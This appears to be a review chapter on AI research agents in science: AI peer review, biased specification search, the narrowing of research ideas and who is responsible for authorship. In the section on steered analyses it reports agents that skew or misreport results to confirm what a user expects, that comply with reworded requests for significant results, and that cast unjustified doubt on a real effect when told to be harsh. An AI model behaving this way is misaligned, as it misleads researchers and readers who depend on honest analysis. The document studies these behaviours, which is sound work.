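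Reviewers also have to rank the problems they find by importance. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviews listed the most damaging objections, such as the use of hand-picked examples, among many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as equally important. An editor with little time could easily do the same.

### What would make it trustworthy

Access to the code, data and logs would help an AI reviewer most, as it did for Luo and colleagues' auditor. The reviewer should also be able to run the code, because its criticisms are much more useful if it can test them.

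Before a journal relies on an AI reviewer, it needs to know how often that reviewer misses errors and how often it objects to sound work. The test on 16 pairs of drafts is a good example of how to measure this, but it was small. A larger version would need papers from each field the journal covers, and someone would have to repeat it when the reviewer's model changes. The reviewer should also come from a different model family than the agent that did the research, and developers should not train that agent on the reviewer's scores.

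*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) followed several of these rules. A Claude agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under a person's direction. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed each report, and had to rerun the analysis, recompute the confidence intervals and check every sentence against the raw records. It refused approval several times, and some studies needed many rounds of review. Most of the changes were to what the reports claimed about their measurements.

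In most of the later refusals, Astra objected to a fix Claude had made to satisfy the previous round, so the review was partly correcting problems it had created. No human rated or adjudicated anything in these studies, so any error both models missed would still be there.

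## Do research agents steer an analysis towards an expected answer?

An analysis can contain no errors and still lean towards one answer, because most datasets allow several reasonable analyses that disagree. In experiments from 2026, agents told to look for support for a hypothesis usually found more of it. Giving agents a belief without telling them to confirm it had a clear effect in one experiment and little or none in two others.

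### One dataset, many defensible analyses

Suppose the researcher in the coffee study has collected all the data. "Sleep" could mean total hours asleep or the time it takes to fall asleep. The researcher could keep or drop nights when a volunteer drank alcohol, and could adjust for the day of the week or not. These three choices, with two options each, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications (complete sets of analysis choices), and a referee might accept any of them.

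In a 2018 study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same football data and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are, and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*). At 0.89, a dark-skinned player's odds of a red card are slightly lower than a light-skinned player's, and at 2.93 they are almost three times as high.

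In a later study, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The organisers catalogued the teams' choices, but the factors they identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates.

### What happens when someone searches

These disagreements become dangerous when one analyst tries many specifications and reports the most convenient one. By the usual standard, a test of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of a "significant" result. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

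1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

With 100 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99%. Specifications for a single dataset reuse most of the same observations, so they are not independent, and the real chance is usually lower but still well above 5%. Trying many specifications and choosing one by its result is similar to picking a run by its test score, except that each analysis can be sound by itself.

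### Beliefs and instructions

Bertran and colleagues ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets: the football data, a trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys on television news and political views. They used four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, and told every agent which quantity to estimate. They also assigned each agent one of five personas. They told one group that the hypothesis was implausible, told another that it was plausible, and gave a third a neutral description. They instructed the other two groups to look for supporting specifications, one mildly and the other aggressively.

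The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most aggressive persona than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 points on the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected 57% of the aggressive runs and 23% of the neutral ones, which reduced but did not eliminate the difference between personas.

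Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an agent a belief can be enough to steer its analysis towards that belief. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs on one of four questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, or 160 in all. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications per round for ten rounds, with access to all its earlier results, then chose one of the 100 to report.

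The two groups of agents tended to reach opposite conclusions on immigration. The average gap between their estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which destroyed any real link with welfare attitudes. The agents still disagreed in the same direction, though by less.

The logs show that both groups got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report. When a simple model showed a small negative association, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and added controls. Both reactions are defensible, but each agent questioned only the result it did not expect.

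Reviewers could not see this from the reports. An independent AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). The experts often disagreed with one another, so these pass rates are rough. More importantly, the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification but not the other 99.

### When the verdict changes but the estimates do not

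Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested newer models on the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026). They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times under each of three instructions. One was neutral, one told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and one told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to that hypothesis.

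| Instruction | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief barely changed either agent's average estimate, and the small changes in their verdicts could be due to chance. The instruction to select results reversed Claude Code's verdicts, but the estimates behind them changed so little that someone who checked only the estimates would have missed the problem. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%.

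Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states beforehand what will count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Claude Code wrote one in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral instruction and in 8 of 20 under the instruction to select. But only 12 plans lacked a rule under the instruction to select, so at least six of the 18 supportive verdicts under that instruction came from runs that had one. Under the neutral instruction, no run with a rule reached a supportive verdict. The instruction therefore probably also affected which rules the agent wrote or how it applied them.

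Beliefs may have affected Miao and colleagues' agents so much more partly because of how much those agents searched. They had ten rounds in which to react to results and then had to pick a single winner, and the gap was close to zero in the first round. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which would hide a biased choice of final estimate. They also used different models and compared a belief with a neutral instruction, rather than comparing two opposing beliefs. No experiment has separated these explanations.

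Instructions can distort an agent's conclusions even when it doesn't choose the analysis. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model fixed summaries of results and collected 480 reports. When the data showed a genuine effect, all 30 reports written under a neutral instruction described it correctly. When told to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, the model cast unjustified doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 reports. A request for an honest assessment that neither softened nor exaggerated the findings caused no such errors on the same data. The result matters because people often ask for harsh criticism to guard against flattery, although the instruction tested was extreme and another language model judged the reports.

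Agents also resist some pressure. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which coding agents refused direct requests for significant results but complied with some reworded requests.

### Chance, model habits and the user's expectation

Some of the variation between analyses is due to chance. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model can give different results from the same prompt and data. That study used code written in a single attempt, but agents vary too. In 20 runs of the same neutral task, Claude Code produced 14 to 107 estimates per run.

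Model families also differ consistently in the methods they choose. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents a decade of trading data on a large stock-market fund and asked each to test six hypotheses on topics such as trading volume and how efficiently the market sets prices. Two established measures of efficiency are autocorrelation, which relates each price change to earlier ones, and variance ratios, which compare price movements over short and long periods. Of the agents running on Claude Sonnet, 87% used autocorrelation, while every agent running on Claude Opus used variance ratios.

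Such a habit can hide an ambiguity in the question. For the volume hypothesis, agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variance between agents. Of 35 Codex agents that Gao and Xiao ran as a check, 34 counted shares, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who used only Codex would have seen near-agreement and might not have noticed the ambiguity.

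Whether variation in results counts as bias depends on how the analysis choices were made. If an agent picks at random among defensible options, the spread of results reflects uncertainty about the answer. It becomes bias when someone picks a run because of its result. Disagreement between model families can also reflect uncertainty, but a single family introduces bias if its usual choices keep leading to one answer and leave out the alternatives, even if nobody wanted that answer. The effect of a user's expectation is the clearest case of bias, because the hoped-for conclusion influences the analysis while the data stay the same.

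### Fixing the analysis in advance

A complete plan written before anyone sees the results prevents a later search for a better answer, but a partial plan may not. Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the measures of immigration and welfare support fixed, and a similar gap between the personas remained. The agents could still choose the countries, the controls and the statistical method.

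The plan must also include the decision rule, and Claude Code's verdicts suggest that the agent should not write this rule after learning which answer the user wants. Wording the request as a question may help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three models from 2025 or earlier and found almost no sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) when the input was a question. It is unclear whether this holds in a long data analysis.

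It is harder to check when a plan was written. If the data already exist, a researcher can try many specifications and then register the one they prefer as if it had been planned. One of Miao and colleagues' agents tried 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for $1.68. A plan is therefore most convincing if the researcher registers it before the data are available. Otherwise, readers could check a log of every analysis to see whether a search came first, provided the researcher cannot leave anything out.

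### Running every reasonable specification

A multiverse analysis runs all the defensible specifications and reports the spread of results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to do this for 324 finance papers, with 62,409 specifications in total. Among papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of specifications agreed on the direction, but only 25% were also significant at the 10% level.

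The 25% average does not mean that three-quarters of the findings are false, because the agents had to rebuild most of the datasets and could reproduce only 42% of the main estimates. Among the claims they did reproduce, the average was 41%. Gao and Xiao also warn against requiring a result to survive every specification, because a true effect can lose significance when an option adds noise. Such a requirement could also lead authors to report only the checks their results pass.

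The percentage is hard to interpret. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica (2026) objects that specifications are not random draws from anything. Suppose coffee shortens sleep in 8 of 10 specifications that use total hours and in none of 10 that use time to fall asleep. The effect appears in 40% of specifications, but if the agent adds ten minor variations on time to fall asleep that also show no effect, the figure drops to 27%, although nobody has learned anything new about coffee. Balaji and colleagues cite a related criticism that a multiverse can become an analytic "black hole" if its options are not carefully selected.

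Reporting which choice changes the answer is more informative, because readers can then argue about that choice. In 50 of 306 claims in the finance study, a single choice decided the outcome, meaning that the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another.

Miao and colleagues use the spread to ask how unusual a published result is. Their "m-value" compares it with the results of many acceptable analyses of the same data:

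m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the published one, share at or above it)

If 1% of the analyses give a result at least as high as the published one, m is 0.02. If the published results were typical, 5% would have an m below 0.05, but 13.5% of the human analyses of immigration did. Miao and colleagues see signs of selective reporting, especially among the significant results. Another possible reason is that about a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only next to the agents' narrower range.

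### Mixing model families

Using several model families helps expose the habits of any one of them. Someone who had used only Codex would have discovered the ambiguity about trading volume by trying other models. But different models can share a habit, and they can all respond to the same user's expectations. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, support for the hypothesis rose in all four models under the more confirmation-seeking personas.

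Some methods may be missing from every model's analyses. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the trading data, whereas 58% of the human teams in the study that inspired the experiment calculated relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may explain part of this difference.

The models also need to work separately. When Gao and Xiao's agents reviewed one another's reports, 42% of them changed a measure, but the overall spread of estimates hardly changed. The agents then read the five top-rated reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. On other questions, they moved towards the measure used in the top-rated reports, and their estimates came much closer together, apparently because they were copying. Agreement reached this way is weak evidence of which analysis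 is better.

### Uncertainty that human teams could not afford to measure

The strongest argument for agents here is that they make an old problem measurable. Researchers have always had to choose between specifications, but they rarely record the ones they tried and dropped, whereas software can log every one an agent runs. Agents are also faster. The human study of trading data took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work, while Gao and Xiao's version with agents took about 25 hours.

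Readers can use this to test published work. In a separate trial on ten papers from a management journal, Gao and Xiao's system cost a median of $56 per paper. Five of the papers made robustness claims that their own data did not support. Such a test can also strengthen a result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them fill in the missing details. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the team's conclusion had not depended on its undocumented choices.

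The low cost of AI analysis helps a researcher who is searching for a convenient answer just as much, and that researcher decides what to publish. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the spread of results with any AI-generated analysis, and to disclose the exact prompts along with the code and data. The prompts would show whether the researcher told the AI to find support for an expected answer, but not whether the researcher left out any runs.

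Someone also has to make sense of all these analyses. When Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices into a fixed list of categories, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit. Balaji and colleagues' ForkSCOPE instead builds the list from the agents' code, which also reveals choices missing from the written reports. People still have to decide which of those choices are acceptable.

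## Does automation narrow what science studies?

The research agents tested so far propose a narrower range of ideas than human researchers do. It is less clear whether agents have narrowed science itself, because most of the evidence from published papers concerns older kinds of AI.

### Why no single study reveals the problem

Homogenisation is the loss of variety in ideas or methods when many researchers rely on the same few models. A referee judging the novelty of one idea would not notice this loss, because the referee compares the idea with earlier work, not with what the same model suggests to other researchers.

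Suppose 100 researchers each think of a new study on coffee and sleep, and another 100 each ask the same model for one:

| What the study would examine | Researchers' own ideas | The model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| How the dose changes the effect | 25 | 60 |
| Genes that affect how fast people break down caffeine | 20 | 30 |
| Dreams | 15 | 10 |
| Night-shift workers | 15 | 0 |
| People who only believe they drank coffee | 15 | 0 |
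| Whether poor sleep leads people to drink more coffee | 10 | 0 |

Each of the 200 ideas may be new and worth testing, but two ideas picked at random from the model's list fall into the same row 45% of the time, compared with 17% for the researchers' list. If poor sleep drives people to drink coffee, anyone who relies on the model's list will miss it.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, found a mild narrowing of research ideas. They gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. The answers fell into 22 distinct groups because two pairs of researchers received near-duplicates, all about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

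Repetition is much worse when one model produces many ideas on one topic. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language technology. They showed it the titles of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, but only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct by an automatic measure of text similarity.

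### Novel ideas that lost their lead

The 2024 experiment is better known for showing that reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than experts' ideas. Forty-nine experts each wrote an idea, and 79 reviewers scored these and the model's top-ranked ideas without knowing which were which. On average, a reviewer scored the model's ideas about 0.9 points higher for novelty on a 10-point scale. The experts' ideas may not have been their best, since most experts came up with theirs on the spot.

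Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested what happened when people carried the ideas out. They randomly assigned 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the experts' to 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours each on the experiments and a short paper. New reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from:

| Criterion (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
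|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were carried out, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas on all four criteria. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The model's earlier lead had depended on reviewers judging proposals before anyone had tried them.

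Newer comparisons also find that the main weakness of AI research is its ideas. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 reviewers scored 96 proposals from six more recent models and 96 human papers from 2026. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Reviewers correctly identified AI proposals 86% of the time, which may have affected their scores, and nobody carried the proposals out. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 71% of the quality gap between AI and human papers to ideas and 29% to execution.

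### How narrow are agents' ideas?

In the largest test so far, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), AI agents generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas as different as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. Each run started from five related papers, and most of the agents could search for more. Tang and Yang measured variety by using software to convert each idea into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and then calculating the average distance between ideas in the same area.

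The agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. The gap appeared in 11 of the 12 fields. The exception was mathematics, which fits the wide range of problems that agents have recently solved there. Using different models widened the spread only a little, since ideas from two different models were still closer together than two human papers. Four of the five models were small and open-weight, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, had a larger gap of about 11%. Some of the difference may come from the models' uniform writing style, which would make the software rate their ideas as more alike.

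The agents mostly looked for new ways to answer existing questions. About 90% of their ideas included a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new question. Many human papers also keep an old question, so the 10.5% alone does not show that agents are narrower. Later human papers that cited the same starting papers provide a stronger comparison. They differed more from the starting papers than the agents' ideas did, and they covered 36.5% of the following year's most popular keywords, compared with 28.5% for the agents.

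In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the aims of studies proposed by people and by language models. They took 11,683 published papers, found four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one, and asked nine models to propose a new idea from those works. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted the ideas by type. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often set out to explain something, measure it or find out where it fails. The instructions to look for gaps across the papers probably contributed to this difference.

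Much of the narrowing may come from letting every agent choose its own topic. Zhong and colleagues had agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash write as many proposals on automated research as people had published papers on it between January and August 2026. They then counted the distinct tasks and methods:

| Source | Tasks | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 |
| Agents choosing freely | 36 | 103 |
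| Agents with an overview of the field | 39 | 114 |
| Agents with assigned topics | 125 | 191 |
| Agents with assigned topics that could see earlier proposals | 192 | 220 |

Telling agents which topics were already crowded hardly helped, but assigning them topics made a large difference and also made the ideas themselves more varied. In research on machine-learning systems, agents using the newest model, K2 Horizon, scored 48.6 out of 100 for variety when they chose their own topics and 82.8 when they were assigned topics, compared with 85.0 for human papers.

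The agents' ideas differed from human research even when they were varied. Across all the experiments, they matched human papers only 18% as well as human papers matched one another. They often addressed the same problem as a human paper but rarely took the same approach. The reviewers' scores suggest that the unmatched ideas were not good directions that people had missed. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 26 points below human papers on expected success, while those with a counterpart scored 15 points below. None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the best agents may do better.

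Training may be one cause of this narrowness. Ding and colleagues cite an argument that models give less varied answers when developers train them on the answers people prefer. Google DeepMind also describes a trade-off in which agents tuned to avoid errors tend towards familiar ideas, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes.

The effect could build on itself. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a process that Peterson calls "knowledge collapse", in which models produce text close to the centre of what they learned, people write under its influence, and later models train on that writing. The experiments above did not test this long-run theory, because they looked only at what models propose now.

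### What 41 million papers show

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) provides the best-known evidence on published science. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods.

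Hao and colleagues trained a language model called BERT to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Checked against experts' labels, it scored 0.875 on a measure where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. Among scientists who began in junior roles, those who used AI led their first project 1.37 years earlier. AI may not have caused all of this, since productive scientists may be more likely to try new tools, and someone who writes many papers has more chances to use AI in one of them. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they do not claim that AI caused it.

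The AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues placed every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured the "diameter" of samples of papers. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. This figure compares two groups of papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has lost 4.63% of its topics.

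Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Some papers that did not cite one another covered very similar topics, which suggests that researchers were unknowingly duplicating work.

Most of this evidence predates research agents. Hao and colleagues divide the history of AI into machine learning up to 2014, deep learning from 2015 to 2022, and generative AI from 2023. Common methods in the flagged papers include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise patterns in images. The researchers found similar results for the generative period but call them preliminary.

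The method also misses AI use that authors don't mention in the title or abstract, such as help with brainstorming or writing. Such use could be common. Jedlička cites estimates from September 2024 that AI had helped write up to 22% of computer science papers and about 9% of mathematics papers.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that many long-running trends in language, reasoning and collaboration continued after 2022. Those trends do not show whether the range of topics has narrowed, and the data end before agents became common. No study of this size yet covers the papers that agents helped to produce in 2026.

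### Which papers and problems get attention

Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for why AI papers cluster. Researchers used AI more on topics with more available data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost nothing to do with how much they used it. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for example, may get less attention because data on them are scarce.

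Citations were also more concentrated among AI papers than among other papers. The most-cited 22% of AI papers received 80% of the citations to AI papers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and 1 when one paper gets them all, was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for other papers.

Which papers agents cite depends heavily on their instructions. Zhong and colleagues scored groups of 300 proposals on whether they cited enough papers and how little their references overlapped. For research on machine-learning systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 3.0 out of 100 when its agents chose their own topics and 14.1 when topics were assigned. K2 Horizon's score rose from 9.3 to 35.7 with the same change. Human-written papers scored 13.5, but there were thousands of them, and a larger collection tends to repeat more references, so the comparison may make the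 agents look better than they are.

There is less evidence on whether agents favour some languages and regions. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that they will favour English-language, Western and highly cited work because it dominates their training data. A researcher who relies on an agent for a literature review might then miss a relevant paper from a regional journal. The prediction is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. Researchers could test it by giving agents questions for which the important papers in several languages are already known, then counting how many the agents find.

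### Producing more and understanding less

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that reliance on AI can make scientists think they understand more than they do. People often mistake knowledge they can look up for knowledge they have, and an AI tool that always has an answer makes this mistake easier. Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions:

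- Scientists may think they understand something deeply because an AI tool can predict it. A model could forecast how long each volunteer in the coffee study will sleep without anyone learning how caffeine keeps people awake.
- They may think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. Someone who saw only the model's ideas about coffee might take them for the whole field.
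- They may think the tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

Messeri and Crockett warn that these illusions make a scientific "monoculture" hard for the scientists in it to notice. The experiments on agents' ideas support part of the argument by showing that a model's suggestions can cover much less than the whole field. But Messeri and Crockett relied on earlier research about how people judge their own knowledge and did not test scientists who use AI, so the claim that agents make scientists overestimate their understanding still needs a direct test.

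A related problem in mathematics is that Lean can certify a proof that nobody understands. Google DeepMind reports that some mathematicians find certain AI proofs too long and hard to follow, though other proofs are short and elegant. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics there, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work out what the discoveries mean and choose the next questions. Sometimes mathematicians come to understand a result quickly. Lance Fortnow reported that researchers found simpler proofs within days after OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the hundreds of other new results mathematicians have understood.

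Junior scientists may lose the practice that teaches them to recognise a bad result. Google DeepMind warns that agents could "de-skill" them before they develop the judgement to supervise agents, and suggests periods of training without AI. It also expects junior scientists to worry that institutions will spend money on computing instead of staff. These are a developer's concerns, not findings.

Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists on the team, compared with 2.89 for other papers. The difference for established scientists was smaller, with averages of 3.58 and 4.01. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead a project. AI may therefore have helped the careers of those who got a place on a team while reducing the number of places. The study did not measure skill, and most of its data come from before agents could do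 a junior scientist's work.

### Can agents widen science instead?

AI could also broaden research by making unfamiliar fields easier to enter. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Eren and Perez, 2025) describes systems that map which researchers work on which concepts. These systems can identify pairs of related ideas that few people are in a position to connect. Don Swanson made this kind of discovery when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, and OpenAI's model used one technique to solve two distant problems in mathematics.

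Agents can clearly make distant connections, but the evidence that they usually do so in everyday use is weaker. In Chen and colleagues' study, models proposed connections far more often than people did, but the papers they connected were already closely related. Tang and Yang's agents stayed closer to their starting papers than human researchers did, even with a search tool.

Agents may also publish more null results, which would save other researchers from repeating failed experiments. In the society of 936 agents, most studies did not report support for their main hypothesis, and the agents wrote them up anyway. But the benefit depends on careful reporting, and many of the abstracts overstated what a non-significant result means.

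Google DeepMind suggests that agents could let small teams pursue ambitious ideas and work across fields, which might especially help poorer countries and institutions. Moving into a new field normally means learning its vocabulary, its standards of evidence and what its referees expect. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) leaves open whether AI reduces this work enough to change what scientists study. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had 1.33 fewer authors on average, but a smaller team is not necessarily working on something new.

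Developers can also design for variety directly. Xu and colleagues' system, DivAlign, generates several ideas for each researcher and then chooses among them with the whole community in mind. It gives each idea a score:

score = fit with the researcher − λ × similarity to the closest idea already chosen for someone else

The weight λ sets how much the system penalises repetition. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a researcher has two options. One has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.9 to a colleague's idea, so it scores 0.62. The other has a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.5, so it scores 0.65 and ranks higher.

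In a test with 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between each idea and its nearest neighbour was 0.608 with this method, compared with 0.663 when everyone was given their best-fitting idea. The ideas kept 99.9% of their fit score, but a language model assigned that score and the researchers did not judge the ideas. The method works only if the researchers share a system that keeps track of what it has suggested to the others.

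## Who is responsible for research done by a machine?

Suppose an agent analyses the data from the coffee study overnight and drafts a paper reporting that afternoon coffee shortens people's sleep by 40 minutes. In the morning the scientist reads the draft, improves a few sentences, signs it and sends it to a journal. A year later another laboratory finds no such effect and works out what went wrong in the first study. The tracker's battery had died on some nights, most of which happened to be coffee nights, and the agent's program counted them as nights of very short sleep.

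Under nearly all journals' rules, the scientist is responsible for this error. The rules are less clear about how much checking would have been enough, and they place no duties on the company that built the agent.

### What journals require

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals, says an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work and, since it is not a legal entity, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Authors who use such a tool to write, make images, or collect or analyse data must name it in the methods section and explain how they used it. The human authors are responsible for the whole manuscript, including the parts the tool produced.

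The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has similar rules. Its *Use of AI by Authors* asks journals to require that authors disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and warns that hiding it may count as misconduct. ICMJE (2026) also expects all authors to be able to review the data behind the results, which in the coffee study would include the tracker records.

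The largest publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, also refuse to list AI tools as authors. Publishers differ more on disclosure. Springer Nature does not require authors to declare AI-assisted copy editing. IOP Publishing encourages authors to be transparent about generative AI in the research as well as the writing, according to Physics World. The norms in *AI and authorship*, from September 2026, cover "analytic agents" and call for disclosure of the model version, the provider, the dates of use and the specific tasks.

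Agents4Science 2025 reversed the usual rule by requiring an AI to do most of the work. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reports that the conference accepted 48 of 314 papers, and that each had to describe how people and AI had collaborated at every stage. Authors had little reason to hide the AI's part, because entry required it. People still had to catch the AI's mistakes. In a study of car towing in San Francisco, the economist Min Min Fong checked the original source and found that the AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in the fee rules.

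### Whether authors disclose AI use

Very few papers in ordinary journals disclose the use of AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. They found that 70% of the journals had an AI policy, usually a disclosure rule, but the use of AI writing tools had still grown dramatically. They also searched the full text of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed using such tools. That is about 0.1% of the papers searched and one in 40 of those suspected of using AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025.

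Some authors who didn't disclose their AI use broke no rule, because publishers may exempt "light editing". Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, quotes a critic who wants publishers to drop this exemption because nobody can tell where light editing ends. The figures cover writing tools and predate the widespread use of research agents, so they don't show how often scientists conceal that an agent ran the whole study. But the likely motive for concealment, fear that readers will think less of the work, would be even stronger in that case.

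### Why an agent cannot be an author

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, give the fullest defence of the current rules. Their argument has four steps:

1. An author must be morally responsible for the paper. If the data prove unreliable, someone has to explain and correct them. Authors must also consent to publication, which takes the ability to make an informed choice.
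2. Only a moral agent can be responsible in this sense, meaning someone who understands a duty and can be moved by it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage, but the blame belongs to the parent who should have been watching.
3. Current research agents are not moral agents. There is too little evidence that they have what moral understanding and motivation require, such as consciousness, self-awareness and the capacity for guilt.
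4. Research agents therefore cannot be authors, and the people who use them must oversee them, disclose what they did and answer for the work after publication.

The third step is the most open to dispute. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers set a less demanding standard for moral agency, and they do not rule out that future systems could meet even the stricter one. But the ban on AI authors does not depend on this step. Even if an agent understood its duties perfectly, a journal could not question or discipline it in any useful way, and the developer might have retired the model by the time anyone doubted the paper.

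The first three steps don't fully support the fourth. Even if the agent is not responsible, it could be that nobody is. Resnik and colleagues reject that outcome as morally indefensible, but needing someone to blame doesn't make any particular person blameworthy. The comparison with the parent is a better reason to hold the scientist responsible, because they chose to run the agent, could have supervised it, and get the credit if the paper succeeds.

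### Answering for work you did not do

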